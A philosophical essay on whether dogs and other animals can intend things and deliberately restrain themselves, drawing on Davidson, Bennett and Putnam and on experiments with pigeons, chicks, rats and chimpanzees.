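Bennett's *Thoughtful Brutes* (1988) shows how easily an animal can seem to act with intention. Peter Marler and his colleagues found that a cockerel that sees an apparent predator is most likely to give an alarm call if there is a hen in the next cage. It is less likely to call if its neighbour is another cockerel, and almost certain not to if the cage is empty or holds a bird of another species. The cockerel seems to be warning the hen on purpose, but it could see into the next cage, so it may have been responding automatically to the two sights together. Bennett wanted to know whether it could learn from experience to treat something new as evidence of a nearby hen, and adjust its calling to match. He thought this kind of flexibility was the only mark of intention, and guessed that the cockerel lacked it.

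He accepted that two accounts of an animal's mind might sometimes fit its behaviour equally well, with no fact to make one of them correct. But he rejected W. V. Quine's view that when we say what an animal thinks, we are only imagining ourselves in its place and speaking for it. Suppose a physiologist knew almost everything about the brain of an animal running from a predator. She might predict that it would run toward a tree and make roughly the movements of climbing, but not that it would escape, since it might not hold on quite tightly enough. Someone who knew only what the animal wanted could predict that it would do something likely to save it, but perhaps not whether it would climb or lie still. Each would know something the other didn't, so talk about wants is more than a substitute for physiology.

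### Being wrong and knowing that one is wrong

Bennett's procedure doesn't answer Davidson's main argument, because someone could accept all of Bennett's predictions and still hold that a creature without the concept of belief has no beliefs. Suppose Malcolm's dog stops barking, sniffs about, and goes over to the maple. It seems to have corrected a mistake, but Davidson would say it has only changed its response, because it can't think that it was wrong.

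Hurley thinks that an animal can act for reasons without being able to think about anyone's beliefs. For example, it might learn that an action is a poor way to get what it wants without realising that its perceptions can mislead it. But it must be able to make mistakes. A thermostat can't, because if it lets the room get too cold, nothing about the thermostat itself makes this a failure to reach one temperature rather than a success in reaching a lower one. Hurley suggests that an animal differs because it is more complex and flexible, and because evolution has given its abilities functions that they can fail to carry out. She admits that this isn't conclusive.

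She also points out that having concepts doesn't remove the difficulty. A monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C may work out that A dominates C, yet be unable to reason the same way about which of three trees has the most fruit. Even when a person who can talk reasons like this, philosophers have found it hard to say whether he has misapplied a general rule or correctly followed a narrower one that covers only rank. If language doesn't settle what makes something a mistake, it is less obvious that only creatures with language can make one.

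Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, asks what Davidson could mean by "the concept of belief". He might mean what psychologists test for in children. In the usual test, a child watches a puppet put a sweet in a box and leave. Someone then moves the sweet to another box, and the child has to say where the puppet will look for it. Most three-year-olds choose the box where the sweet is now, so they don't seem to understand that the puppet has a false belief. But these children have plenty of beliefs about sweets. Davidson might instead mean only a sense that things are a certain way however they seem, but it isn't clear why that would require language. Roskies also considers an intermediate reading, on which a creature must be able to attribute mental states to others. She concludes, in the section *Davidson's Master Argument*, that the argument fails. Davidson could reply that three-year-olds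 already have the concept in some simpler form, since they can talk, but he would have to say what that form is and why no dog could have it.

Hans-Johann Glock challenges lingualism in another way. In *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019), he distinguishes acting for a reason from reflecting on one, and argues that reasons are objective conditions. If a walker turns back because the bridge is down, her reason is the state of the bridge, not her belief about it. A dog could turn back for the same reason, even if it could never ask whether the reason was a good one. If Glock is right, deliberate restraint may not require a creature to think of its reason as a reason. The terrier would still have to be aware of an urge to bite, and Glock's point doesn't show that it is.

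Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, replies with an argument about intentions for the future. She grants lingualists that conceptual thought and language depend on each other, but denies that plans have to be made of concepts. Chimpanzees in the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast hunt in groups, and she suggests that before a hunt, one might anticipate driving the prey toward another member of the group. It would then have an intention with nonconceptual content before it had begun to act on it. Something like this may be true of a man who can find his way through his old neighbourhood but can't list the turns.

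Kaufmann assumes that animals without language can think, so her argument wouldn't have persuaded Davidson. She also acknowledges that it is controversial whether chimpanzees coordinate their hunts or simply chase the same prey at the same time. But anyone who says that creatures without language can't have intentions for the future because they lack concepts now has to explain why intending something requires concepts.

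None of these replies proves that Malcolm's dog believes the cat is up the oak. But the claim that belief requires the concept of belief now looks doubtful, and Davidson offered little more than an analogy for his claim that having this concept requires language. So the case that the dog can't intend anything is weak.

### What "intends" might mean

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, thought that both sides were too confident. In his view, they disagree about whether the concept of belief properly applies to animals, not about what animals are like, so learning more about animal psychology wouldn't settle the matter. The same may be true of intention, so it matters whether the word has two senses or one sense that we check in different ways, though a third view is possible.

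If "intends" has two senses, "the dog intends to catch the cat" may mean only that the dog's movements are directed at the cat and change when the cat moves. "The woman intends to catch the seven o'clock train" means that she has decided to catch it in light of what she believes. Someone who agrees with Davidson could still say that dogs intend things in the first sense, and Hampshire's claim that intending requires an ability to announce one's intentions suggests a similar view. On this view, the terrier does not restrain itself as Paul did. Experiments could still show why it no longer snaps, but not that it held back in Paul's sense.

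If "intention" has only one sense, the terrier might have done exactly what Paul did. If it is aware of an urge to snap and holds back because it expects the newspaper, then it is restraining itself deliberately, even if we can never find out because it can't tell us. This view is simple, but it understates the importance of language. Being able to redescribe the punch to himself affected what Paul could do, not just what we could learn about him.

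On the third view, intention is one general kind of thing that takes different forms, as breathing does. A woman and a trout both breathe in the same sense of the word, since both take in oxygen and get rid of carbon dioxide. But they breathe in different ways, one with lungs and the other with gills, and neither can breathe where the other does. Lungs and gills are therefore more than different places to look when checking whether something is breathing.

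A dog and a person may both pursue an end, choose what to do based on how things seem to them, and sometimes fail, yet differ in what can change their aims. You can get a woman to give up on the seven o'clock train by telling her that the railway has cancelled it. To get Malcolm's dog away from the oak, you would have to let it see, hear or smell that the cat was somewhere else. This fits Marcus's view that a cat's aims exist only in what the cat is doing. On this account, the terrier may really intend to avoid the newspaper, and may hold back a snap to do so. But its restraint would differ in form from Paul's, because nobody could have argued the terrier into it or out of it.

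This last view is attractive, but it adds little to the claim that "intends" has two senses unless we can say what the two forms of intention have in common. We can do this for breathing, which we can define without mentioning gills or lungs. For intention, the best candidate is probably what Bennett and Hurley describe, an aim that an animal can pursue by various means and that helps to explain what it does in light of what it perceives. If this explains much of what both dogs and people do, it is reasonable to think that "intends" has a general meaning that covers both.

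### If meaning were a method of checking

One theory of meaning would make it impossible to choose between two of these views. Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists in the 1920s and 1930s, said that the meaning of a statement is the method of its verification. On this theory, to know what "the bath is hot" means is to know how to find out whether it is true.

Suppose we check what Paul intends by asking him and watching him, and check what the terrier intends only by watching it. One person says that "intends" therefore has two senses, and another says that it has one sense and two methods of checking. If the meaning of a word is just the method of checking whether it applies, then using two methods gives "intends" two senses, and the second person has agreed with the first without realising it. No experiment could then show that one was right and the other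 wrong, because their claims would differ only in wording.

A defender of Schlick might say that the meaning consists of all the ways of checking combined. Then "intends" would have partly the same meaning when applied to Paul and to the terrier, because we can check both cases by watching. But we could describe this overlap as one sense with a check missing or as two closely related senses, and we would still have no reason to prefer one description.

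So anyone who thinks there is a real choice here has to reject the theory, and there are good reasons to reject it. When nobody answers Maria's bell but her car is in the drive, we think one of the two checks is misleading. This makes sense only if "at home" refers to something that neither check defines. The question about dogs is whether "intends" also refers to something our checks don't define.

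### People who never show pain

In "Brains and Behavior" (1963), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam described a case in which a state of mind exists without most of its usual evidence. He imagined a community of "super-spartans", whose adults have trained for years to suppress all involuntary pain behaviour. They don't wince, scream or clutch the part that hurts. They feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but they hide it, with a great effort of will, for reasons they consider important. If you ask one of them, she may tell you in a pleasant, even voice that she is in agony.

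Putnam was arguing against philosophers who thought that to talk about pain is to talk about pain behaviour, or about dispositions to it. They could reply that the super-spartans still tell us about their pain, and are still disposed to scream, since they would do so if they gave up their ideals. So Putnam imagined a further community that had given up even the reports, whose members say they don't know what pain is. He thought that they might still be in pain, and that we might one day find this out in some other way, perhaps from waves given off by their brains.

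The super-spartan example seems to show that someone can be in pain without showing any of the usual signs. The terrier that doesn't stiffen or growl when a visitor takes its collar may likewise have a strong urge to bite, though we might naturally conclude that it no longer feels like biting. Gantt's dogs no longer lifted a paw at a signal, but their hearts could still race, which shows that a dog can keep part of a response that an onlooker wouldn't notice.

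It doesn't follow that the terrier has a hidden urge, any more than it follows that every calm person is in agony. We believe that the super-spartans feel pain because they tell us so and because, Putnam adds, their children behave as ours do when something hurts. In the community that never mentions pain, we could read it from brain waves only if we had some reason to connect those waves with pain. Bennett argues that we would link something in the brain with a state of mind only if each went with some relevant kind of behaviour. So a creature can be in a state without showing the usual evidence, but we probably couldn't know that it was unless we had seen that evidence in other cases. We know that the terrier used to snap, and we could compare its heart rate with that of dogs that never have.

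Pain may also differ from intention, since a creature could perhaps be in pain without having any beliefs, while an intention may depend on what else the creature believes. But intentions can go unseen. A woman may decide in October to leave her husband in the spring, and for months tell nobody and behave as usual. Nobody watching her could detect her intention, though she could usually tell us about it.

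### Whether a person's word is only a check

We usually believe people when they say what they are going to do, without waiting for them to prove reliable. We trust a thermometer, by contrast, because its readings have agreed with others. So what the woman said about her intention isn't only a check, as a thermometer reading is. She also doesn't need to consult any evidence if she has decided, as Hampshire and Hart pointed out. Davidson thought this was generally true of what people know about their own minds, and he traced it to the fact that a person doesn't have to interpret herself as she interprets others.

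People can still be wrong about their reasons, as Paul would be if he had really held back out of fear, and they can also be wrong about what they intend. A man who tells his friends every January that he is going to learn Portuguese, but never opens a textbook, may sincerely think he intends to learn it. His friends may reasonably think he only likes the idea. Here, what he says is evidence of what he intends, but what he does may be stronger evidence.

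But saying what one will do can also commit one to doing it. If Paul tells his wife that he will ring Neil on Sunday and then doesn't, she may ask him why. He might have forgotten, changed his mind, or lied to her. If he forgot, his mistake was in not ringing on Sunday rather than in what he told her, whereas a wrong thermometer reading is a fault in the thermometer. Dogs take no part in this practice of saying what one will do and answering for it afterwards, which is a large part of how people intend things together.

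A human intention need not include a report of it. The woman who means to leave in the spring hasn't explicitly said so, even to herself. The ability to say what one intends is more plausibly part of human intention, though more so for some intentions than for others. A man who ducks under a low branch could tell us that he was avoiding it, but being able to tell us seems to add nothing to the ducking. A dog might duck in the same way and for the same reason.

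Other intentions seem to need words, or something that serves the same purpose. Wittgenstein remarked that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it tomorrow. Bennett similarly pointed out that a dog may hide from a man who looks like someone who kicked it yesterday, yet have no thought about yesterday. It may also hide from everyone who looks like that, without the general thought that such people are dangerous. He suspected that only a language with a past tense and words such as "all" could show that a creature had thoughts about the past or general thoughts. He also doubted that behaviour without language could show that a creature thought about itself as a thinker. A 1998 dissertation, also called *Animal Minds*, disputes part of this and describes a case in which a creature without language is supposed to show that it has beliefs about beliefs.

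Bennett thought that language matters for having such thoughts as well as for showing them, but admitted that he didn't know what the connection was. Whether a creature needs language may depend on what it intends. If the terrier keeps its mouth shut because it expects a blow, its lack of language probably only makes its reason harder for us to discover. But a resolution never to snap at a visitor again, even if one trod on its tail, would cover every visitor, including those it had never met, and it is hard to see how a creature without words could have such a general thought.

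## Pigeons and rats whose food depends on what they do

For decades, psychologists have changed what pigeons, chicks and rats gain or lose by their actions, much as we would need to do with the terrier, but with food instead of visitors. In some of these experiments, the animal gets food only if it holds back.

### Pecks that cancel the food

Suppose a hungry pigeon is in a box with a small disc on the wall, called a key, and a feeder below it. Every so often the key lights up for a few seconds, and then the feeder offers grain. The pigeon gets the grain whatever it does, but it soon starts pecking the lit key. Brown and Jenkins tried this in 1968, and 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, as *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports.

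Williams and Williams, in *Auto-maintenance in the Pigeon* (1969), added a rule that if the bird pecked the lit key, the light went off and no grain came on that trial. A pigeon that never pecked the key would have got all of its grain. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that most of the birds pecked less than before but didn't stop, and they lost a significant amount of food. One bird got over 90% of the food. Psychologists call this persistent pecking negative automaintenance.

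The usual explanation is that pigeons peck at things that signal food, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at them. Whenever the bird doesn't peck the light, grain follows, which keeps the light attractive. Woodard, Ballinger and Bitterman (1974), in *Autoshaping*, compared three key colours. With one colour the pigeons got food only if they pecked, with another only if they didn't, and with the third never. They generally pecked the first colour most and the third least. If they had learned only from the results of pecking, they should have pecked the second colour least, because it was the only one where pecking lost them food.

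In another experiment, reported in *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons* (1973), one key colour signalled food and another signalled a shock, and a peck prevented whichever was due. The pigeons pecked when food was coming, and so lost it, but didn't peck when a shock was coming, so they were shocked.

### How much the birds held back

Later experimenters disagreed about how bad pigeons are at this. Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, gave twelve pigeons between 17 and 27 sessions in which pecking cancelled the food. The birds almost stopped pecking, averaging 1.3 pecks a minute. It made little difference whether they had first had about 15 or about 200 sessions in which pecking did not cancel the food.

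The light may explain part of the disagreement. In the 1969 experiment a peck turned it off at once, and a pigeon may find that rewarding, perhaps because the light normally goes off just as grain arrives. Hursh and colleagues (1974) tested this idea. According to the summary on Behaviorist Book Club, most of their pigeons never pecked the key, and the few that did pecked only when this turned off the light. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in a 1979 experiment that Behaviorist Book Club also lists, pigeons kept pecking even though each peck delayed both the change in the light and the food.

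Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the pigeons in the two studies differed. They built a computer model in which one part learns what each action leads to, including that pecking loses food, and the other learns only how attractive each object is. The model adds the two together before it chooses an action. The simulated pigeons behaved like those of Williams and Williams when the second part had a lot of influence, and like those of Sanabria and colleagues when it had little. Lesaint and colleagues chose the model's values by hand to match these results, so the model shows that individual differences could produce both results, but not that they did.

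When pecking a lit key cancels food, a pigeon may peck less because it has learned that pecking loses food, or because its pecks have made grain follow the light less often, which alone would make the light less attractive. Schwartz and Williams separated these possibilities in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*. When the key was red, a peck cancelled the food. When it was white, pecking made no difference, and the experimenters gave food as often as the bird had got it on red trials. The two colours were therefore equally good signals of food. The pigeons still behaved differently on red trials, so they had learned something about what their pecks did, although they didn't stop pecking altogether.

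Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, show what can happen when a pigeon does stop, plotting one bird's pecks over forty trials. At first it pecked on every trial and got no food. After a while it stopped, food followed the light again, and the bird went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule produces a cycle of this kind even if the pigeon has no idea what its pecks do. Suppose the light starts with a value of 100, αβ is 0.2 as before, and the bird pecks whenever the light's value is above 50. It pecks four times without getting grain, and the value falls to 80, 64, 51.2 and 41. On the fifth trial it doesn't peck, so it gets grain, and the value rises to 52.8. It pecks again on the sixth trial and on every other trial after that. The real pigeon took longer over each cycle, so the example is too simple, but it shows how a bird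 could leave the key alone half the time without restraining itself, because on those trials it isn't drawn to the light strongly enough to peck.

Paul would have been in a similar condition if he had hit Neil whenever he was angry and left him alone otherwise. We wouldn't say that he restrained himself when he left Neil alone.

### Chicks that had to walk away from their food

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested forty hungry chicks in a long, narrow alley with a food cup that moved when they did. The chicks were a few days old and had spent nearly all their lives in small, dark cages. For twenty of them, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If a chick 50 centimetres from the cup walked 10 centimetres toward it, the cup moved 20 centimetres away, so the gap grew to 60. If the chick instead walked 50 centimetres away from the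 cup, the cup caught up with it. For the other twenty, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking further than usual.

Each chick had a hundred trials over ten days, with up to a minute per trial to reach the cup. For half of the chicks in each group, the walls moved with the cup.

| How the cup moved | Trials on which the chick reached it |
| --- | --- |
| Twice as far as the chick, with the walls | 22% |
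| Twice as far as the chick, cup alone | 35% |
| Half as far as the chick, with the walls | 94% |
| Half as far as the chick, cup alone | 99% |

Most of the chicks in the first two groups drove the cup away by chasing it. Five of them never got past the easiest starting position, less than 8 centimetres from the food. When Hershberger switched the machinery off on the last day, they walked straight to the cup nearly every time, so they were strong enough to reach it and wanted the food.

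Some chicks came closer to holding back. When the cup moved alone, they could learn to walk to a piece of glitter tape that marked where the cup would meet them. They improved for a few days and then got worse, because they began to turn toward the cup before reaching the tape and then chased it away. Hershberger thought that the cup tempted them more as it came nearer. One chick in another group stretched its neck, looked above the cup and stepped sideways until the tape was in front of it. It missed only 6 of its last 60 trials this way, but if it put its head down in the wrong place, it chased the cup like the others.

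Hershberger concluded that a chick chooses what to approach, and that its legs then work automatically to make that thing look bigger. Normally this brings the chick to its food. When the food cup moves away, the same automatic correction takes the chick further from it, like a heater wired to come on when the room is too warm. Hershberger was willing to say that the chick intended to reach the cup. Heyes and Dickinson treat the same behaviour as evidence that approaching food isn't intentional, because it doesn't depend on what the chick has learned about the results of walking.

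Part of this disagreement is about the word "intended", which, as Hershberger uses it, would seem to apply to the heater as well. Bennett's rule is that we don't need to mention wants when one mechanism explains every case. If we follow it, we have little reason to credit the five chicks that only ever chased the cup with an intention. The chick that stepped sideways is a better candidate, because it found an unusual way to its food.

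These failures also make it harder to be sure about the cat in the grass. We supposed that it keeps still because moving would scare the bird. But natural selection could have produced cats that freeze whenever a bird looks up, and in an ordinary garden the two kinds of cat would behave alike. Heyes and Dickinson argue that we can tell them apart only where the natural response has the wrong result. We would have to put the cat where birds came closer to cats that moved, and see whether it learned to stop freezing.

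If an animal didn't learn, we should be careful about what we conclude from that. Hershberger's chicks had barely walked before the experiment. Lesaint and colleagues also cite work in which many human adults had difficulty learning to get a reward by not acting, and nobody infers from this that people never restrain themselves. A creature may be unable to act against a strong natural tendency in one task and still do other things for reasons.

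### Making the food unattractive

In outcome devaluation, the experimenter changes how much an animal wants the results of an action without changing the results themselves. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, somewhere else, it eats some of the pellets and gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill, and this is repeated until it refuses to eat them. When the rat returns to the lever, it should press less than before if it used to press because it expected and wanted pellets, but just as much if the sight of the lever simply sets off pressing.

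The experimenter gives no pellets in this last test. If pellets still came, the rat might stop pressing just because presses brought food it now disliked. Without pellets, the rat can press less from the start only by combining what it learned at the lever with what it learned elsewhere about the food.

In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson gave rats one kind of pellet for pressing a lever and another kind regardless of what they did. They then used illness to make some rats dislike the pellets they had worked for and others dislike the free ones. When tested, the rats that disliked the pellets they had worked for pressed less. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food they had eaten in the box, so neither illness nor a general dislike of the box explains the difference. The rats' pressing was goal-directed action, behaviour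 that depends on what a creature expects to result and how much it now wants that result.

Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, found that practice can make rats' pressing less sensitive to the value of the food it earns. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets had made them ill. Rats that had earned 500 went on pressing about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. Their pressing had become a habit, a response triggered by its usual circumstances regardless of what the result is now worth. Similarly, someone might drive halfway to his old office on the first day of a new job.

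### How reliably practice produces habits

Later work with rats showed that long practice doesn't always turn an action into a habit. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010), in *Choice and Contingency in the Development of Behavioral Autonomy during Instrumental Conditioning*, found that rats formed a habit when they practised one action for one food, but not when they practised two actions for two foods. Steinfeld and Bouton (2021), in *Renewal of Goal Direction with a Context Change after Habit Learning*, moved rats with a well-practised habit to a different box and found that their pressing once again depended on how much they wanted the food. The rats had evidently still known what pressing led to after all that practice.

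The results with people are less consistent. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A Specific Role for Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum in Human Habit Learning*, had people press buttons for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had practised for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had practised for three days didn't. In *Shifting the Balance between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues (2018) report five experiments in which extra practice failed to produce habits. In *Determining the Effects of Training Duration on the Behavioral Expression of Habitual Control in Humans*, Pool and colleagues (2022) combined the results of several laboratories and found no overall effect of longer training.

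People do still have habits. Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Dependent Competition between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation*, taught people to press particular keys for particular symbols, then changed which keys were correct. After long practice, people who had to answer very quickly tended to press the old key, but with slightly more time they pressed the new one. Perhaps people in the earlier experiments also had habits but had enough time to override them.

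We therefore can't assume that a dog keeps its mouth shut by habit just because it has done so for five years. There is some evidence that a long history matters when an animal has to stop doing something. In an experiment with eight pigeons, described in an abstract on Behaviorist Book Club, inexperienced birds soon pecked much less when pecking cancelled their food, while birds with years of training took far longer to cut back. But Sanabria and colleagues found that birds came close to stopping whether their histories were long or short.

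### Heyes and Dickinson's two conditions

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that an animal's action is intentional only if a belief about what the action leads to and a desire for that result combine rationally to produce it. To test for the belief, researchers change what the action leads to and see whether the animal changes what it does. Most of Hershberger's chicks failed this test. To test for the desire, researchers change how much the animal wants the result. A rat passes this test if it presses a lever less for pellets it no longer likes.

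One test isn't enough to show intention. Poling and Poling (1978), in *Automaintenance in guinea pigs*, presented a lever just before each delivery of food, and the guinea pigs kept touching it, though they didn't need to do so to get the food. They seldom touched the lever when they could eat as much of the same food as they liked, but they went on touching it when the food they could eat freely was of a different kind. How often they touched the lever seems to have depended on how much they wanted that particular food. But they need not have believed that touching it did anything, because a hungry animal may simply be drawn to whatever signals food.

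The best-known rats to pass both tests learned, while hungry, to press a lever for dry pellets and pull a chain for sugar water. Dickinson and Dawson then made them thirsty. According to Papineau's *Human Minds*, the rats didn't favour the chain straight away. But if they had once drunk sugar water while thirsty, even well away from the apparatus, they pulled the chain the next time they were put in the apparatus thirsty, although pulling it had never quenched their thirst before. Dickinson took this to show that the rats had combined two pieces of information, that the chain gives sugar water and that sugar water quenches thirst.

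Papineau agrees that the rats made an inference but denies that they needed anything like sentences in their heads to make it. On his account, because sugar water had satisfied their hunger, they came to want it for itself and became disposed to pull the chain whenever they wanted it. Drinking it while thirsty made them want it when thirsty. Together, these two dispositions lead a thirsty rat to pull the chain. If he is right, creatures without language can easily meet Heyes and Dickinson's conditions. This supports the view that dogs have intentions, but Hampshire would say that the conditions leave out what matters, since a rat can meet them without ever asking what it is going to do.

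Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the conditions are too strict. They argued that no experiment can refute a claim about a belief on its own, because one can always keep the claim and change another assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give the thirsty rats as an example. An experimenter who made rats thirsty without first letting them drink sugar water in that state would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the rats had no desires. But Heyes and Dickinson reply that we must still give up talk of intentions under some conditions, or we will end up attributing intentions to sunflowers that turn toward the light.

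Allen and Bekoff also suggested that Hershberger's chicks may have had a sensible belief. The chicks did reach the cup on about 30% of trials, which might have been enough to convince them that running toward food gets them food. Heyes and Dickinson answer with the pigeon that stopped pecking and started again. It went back to pecking *because* holding back had worked, and no belief about pecking would make that rational. Their reply is strong for that pigeon but weaker for the chicks, which were walking rather than pecking, and for the many pigeons that did learn to leave the key alone.

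A third objection is that an intentional state might affect behaviour without any practical reasoning. For instance, a bee's map of its surroundings might really be about them even if the bee never acts for a reason. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could tell, unless the bee did something that made sense in light of the map. It is fair to ask for such evidence, but a creature that fails the tests might still have intentional states, just as Putnam's super-spartans feel pain without showing it.

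### The same test for holding back

These experiments mostly test why an animal does something. To test why an animal holds back, we could give it a reason to leave something alone, remove that reason in a different setting, and see whether the animal starts again before it can learn anything new.

Suppose a rat presses a lever for sugar water. Pellets also drop into a tray occasionally, and the experimenter now arranges for each press to cancel the next pellet. The rat prefers the pellets, so it stops pressing. In another room, it repeatedly eats pellets and becomes ill, until it refuses them. Then it returns to the lever, and the experimenter gives it neither pellets nor sugar water. If the rat had been holding back to save the pellets, it should start pressing again, since it still wants the sugar water but no longer wants the pellets. If training had merely weakened its tendency to press,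 or the box containing the lever had become a signal that suppressed pressing, it should still not press.

This would be a better test than the usual one in one respect. A rat that presses less after an illness may just be listless, but listlessness wouldn't make it press more. The experimenter would still need a second group of rats that had learned to dislike some other food, to check that illness doesn't make rats restless. The first few minutes would matter most, because later any rat might notice that the pellets had stopped coming. A rat that didn't start pressing might not yet have found out that it no longer liked the pellets.

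Six of the eight pigeons described on Behaviorist Book Club pecked little or not at all when pecking cancelled their food, and pecked consistently once it produced food again. This is partial evidence of restraint, because it shows that they hadn't lost the ability to peck or permanently lost the inclination. But they may have started again because their first few pecks brought grain, which would be new training. Heyes and Dickinson's pigeon doesn't help here, because it started again while it still had every reason to hold back.

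Bouton and Schepers (2015), in *Renewal after the Punishment of Free Operant Behavior*, shocked rats for pressing a lever in one box and found that they pressed again in another. In a further experiment, they shocked rats for one action in the first box and a different action in the second. The rats did more of each action in the box where it hadn't brought shocks, so they weren't simply afraid of one box. Still, moving a rat changes the signals around it as well as its reasons, and the same is true of taking the terrier to the park.

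Fernando and colleagues (2014) changed only the reason for the behavior, although their rats were acting rather than holding back. In *Free-Operant Avoidance Behavior by Rats after Reinforcer Revaluation Using Opioid Agonists and D-Amphetamine*, rats learned to press a lever to avoid shocks. They then received some shocks under morphine, with no lever in the box, which presumably made the shocks seem less bad. When the lever was returned, they pressed it less, without any drug or shocks, than rats that had received the morphine and the shocks at separate times. One could give the same treatment to rats that had stopped pressing because pressing brought a shock, and see whether they started again.

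If they did, it might be because they no longer expected anything very bad to follow a press. But a rat that was merely afraid of the lever might also lose some of its fear once shocks hurt less. An experimenter could separate these explanations with a single lever that the rat can push left or right, following left pushes with a shock and right pushes with a loud noise. If the rat got used to the noise elsewhere and then began pushing right but still not left, fear of the lever couldn't be the reason, because both pushes use the same lever. This result wouldn't rule out Solomon's suggestion that an animal can come to fear the feeling of its own movement, since pushing right feels different from pushing left.

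If a rat passed even this test, we would have good grounds to think it held back for a reason it had at the time. But deliberate restraint also requires the rat to be aware that it wants to push the lever, and it could pass the test without that awareness.

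## Animals that wait for a larger reward

Experiments on waiting come closer to testing whether an animal is aware of what it is inclined to do. While food is within reach, some animals do other things that seem to help them leave it alone.

The best-known experiment of this kind used children. An experimenter gives a child a marshmallow and tells her that she can eat it now, or have two if she waits until the experimenter comes back. According to The Conversation's *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self-control, like chimps and crows*, about half of children between three and five eat the first marshmallow. Psychologists call the experiment a test of delay of gratification, which means leaving one reward alone to get a better one later. Nobody can explain the terms to an animal, so it has to learn from practice that it won't get the better reward if it takes the first one.

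The terrier's training made snapping unpleasant, so when the dog stands still, it may not want to snap. Nothing has made marshmallows unpleasant for the child, and she would enjoy eating this one. She can also take it at any moment, so deciding once to wait isn't enough.

Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, sets out what should count as a test of self-control. The animal must know of at least two options and be able to get either. Both must be worth something to it, but it must prefer one if all else is equal. The preferred option must also take more to get, usually more time but sometimes more effort. By this standard, the pigeons that lost grain by pecking a lit key weren't taking a test of self-control, because pecking gained them nothing and they only had to stop. Beran accepts that self-control can also involve acting, as when someone stays late at work for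 extra pay although she would rather go home.

### Choosing to wait and going on waiting

An animal may choose the larger reward and then fail to wait for it. *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* distinguishes choosing a delay from keeping to it while the immediate reward is still available. Beran describes a task that combines the two. An animal chooses between a few pieces of food now and a larger number later. If it chooses the larger number, the pieces arrive one at a time within its reach, and no more come once it starts eating. Capuchin monkeys often chose the larger number and then began eating so early that they got less than the smaller option would have given them. Chimpanzees often chose the larger number and waited until all the food had arrived.

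The capuchins' behaviour looks foolish, but a common account of how animals value delayed rewards predicts something like it. On this account, a reward of size A that will arrive after a delay D is worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k says how steeply delay reduces the value. Let k be 1 and measure the delay in seconds. Suppose a pigeon can have 2 grams of grain in ten seconds or 4 grams in fourteen. The smaller amount is now worth 2/11, or 0.18, and the larger is worth 4/15, or 0.27, so the pigeon prefers to wait. Ten seconds later the smaller amount is available at once and is worth 2, while the larger is still four seconds away and is worth only 0.8. The pigeon now prefers the smaller amount, although it has learned nothing new about either. If each second of delay instead removed the same proportion of a reward's value, the ratio between the two would never change, and neither would the pigeon's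 preference.

In *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974), George Ainslie gave pigeons a choice between a small reward that came soon and a larger one that came later. Before the choice, they could peck a key that did nothing except remove the option of the small reward. Some of the pigeons learned to peck it.

The pigeon need not foresee any temptation to peck the early key. At that point it values the larger reward more than the small one, and pecking the early key has led to the larger reward before. The peck also removes the small reward, so the pigeon then has nothing to resist. A man who asks his wife to hide the biscuits also avoids the need for restraint, but he does so on purpose, because he foresees that he will be tempted.

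### Chimpanzees with toys

*Chimpanzees use self-distraction to cope with impulsivity* (Evans and Beran, 2007) describes a test of four chimpanzees that couldn't remove the temptation. Sweets dropped through a tube into a container until the chimpanzee took the container, so the longer it waited, the more sweets it got. In some sessions the chimpanzees also had things to play with. *Chimps practice self control* (Hopkin, 2007) lists toothbrushes, picture magazines, and zips and clips that they could take apart.

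The chimpanzees waited longer when they had toys. Scientific American's *Monkey See, Monkey Ignore* gives averages of 17 sweets with toys and 11 without. A new sweet arrived every thirty seconds, so they waited about three minutes longer with toys. Hopkin reports that the two older chimpanzees, Lana and Sherman, both in their thirties, waited for up to about eighteen minutes, while the two younger ones sometimes waited only thirty seconds.

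This result alone would show only that toys distract chimpanzees, not that chimpanzees use toys to distract themselves. Evans and Beran therefore added a condition in which the chimpanzees had the toys and could see the sweets piling up, but couldn't reach them. If they played just because they liked the toys, or because waiting was dull, they should have played about as much in this condition. Three of the four played more when they could reach the sweets. Evans and Beran concluded that the animals used the toys to help themselves resist temptation. Evans told Hopkin that he had expected the toys to distract the chimpanzees, but had not expected them to use the toys for that purpose.

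The review *Chimpanzee Cognitive Control* calls this behaviour strategic and discusses it alongside experiments in which chimpanzees looked for information they needed. If both readings are right, chimpanzees keep some track of their own states, both what they don't know and what they are tempted to do.

### Did they manage their own inclination?

The chimpanzees may have played more when they could reach the sweets because they were agitated, not because they were trying to help themselves wait. Food they could take but were leaving alone probably agitated them more than food behind a barrier, and an agitated chimpanzee may pick up whatever is nearest. Playing would then help it wait, even if it wasn't playing for that reason. Similarly, a man waiting for a job interview may fidget more than he would at home, straightening his tie ten times. The fidgeting may calm him, but he probably isn't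 doing it to calm himself.

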